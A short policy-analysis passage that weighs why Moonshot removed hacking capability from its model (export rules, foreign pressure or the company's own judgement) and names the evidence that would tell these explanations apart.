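Knowing when Moonshot decided on the cut would help distinguish these explanations. If it decided before July, the sanctions debate is an unlikely cause. If Moonshot offers Chinese customers a version with the hacking material left in, that would suggest it was responding to export rules or foreign governments, since a company worried about misuse would want to limit its domestic service too.

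If Chinese companies with few foreign customers make similar cuts when the export controls take effect, Chinese policy is the likely reason for Moonshot's cuts. If only companies with large foreign sales do so, foreign pressure is more likely. If Moonshot also removed dangerous biology without any government asking, or kept limiting hacking skills after both governments had lost interest, its own judgement would be the best explanation.

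A California effect might also occur through Moonshot's lobbying. If the company weakened its model to keep foreign customers, it would have a reason to ask Beijing to require DeepSeek and Alibaba to do the same.
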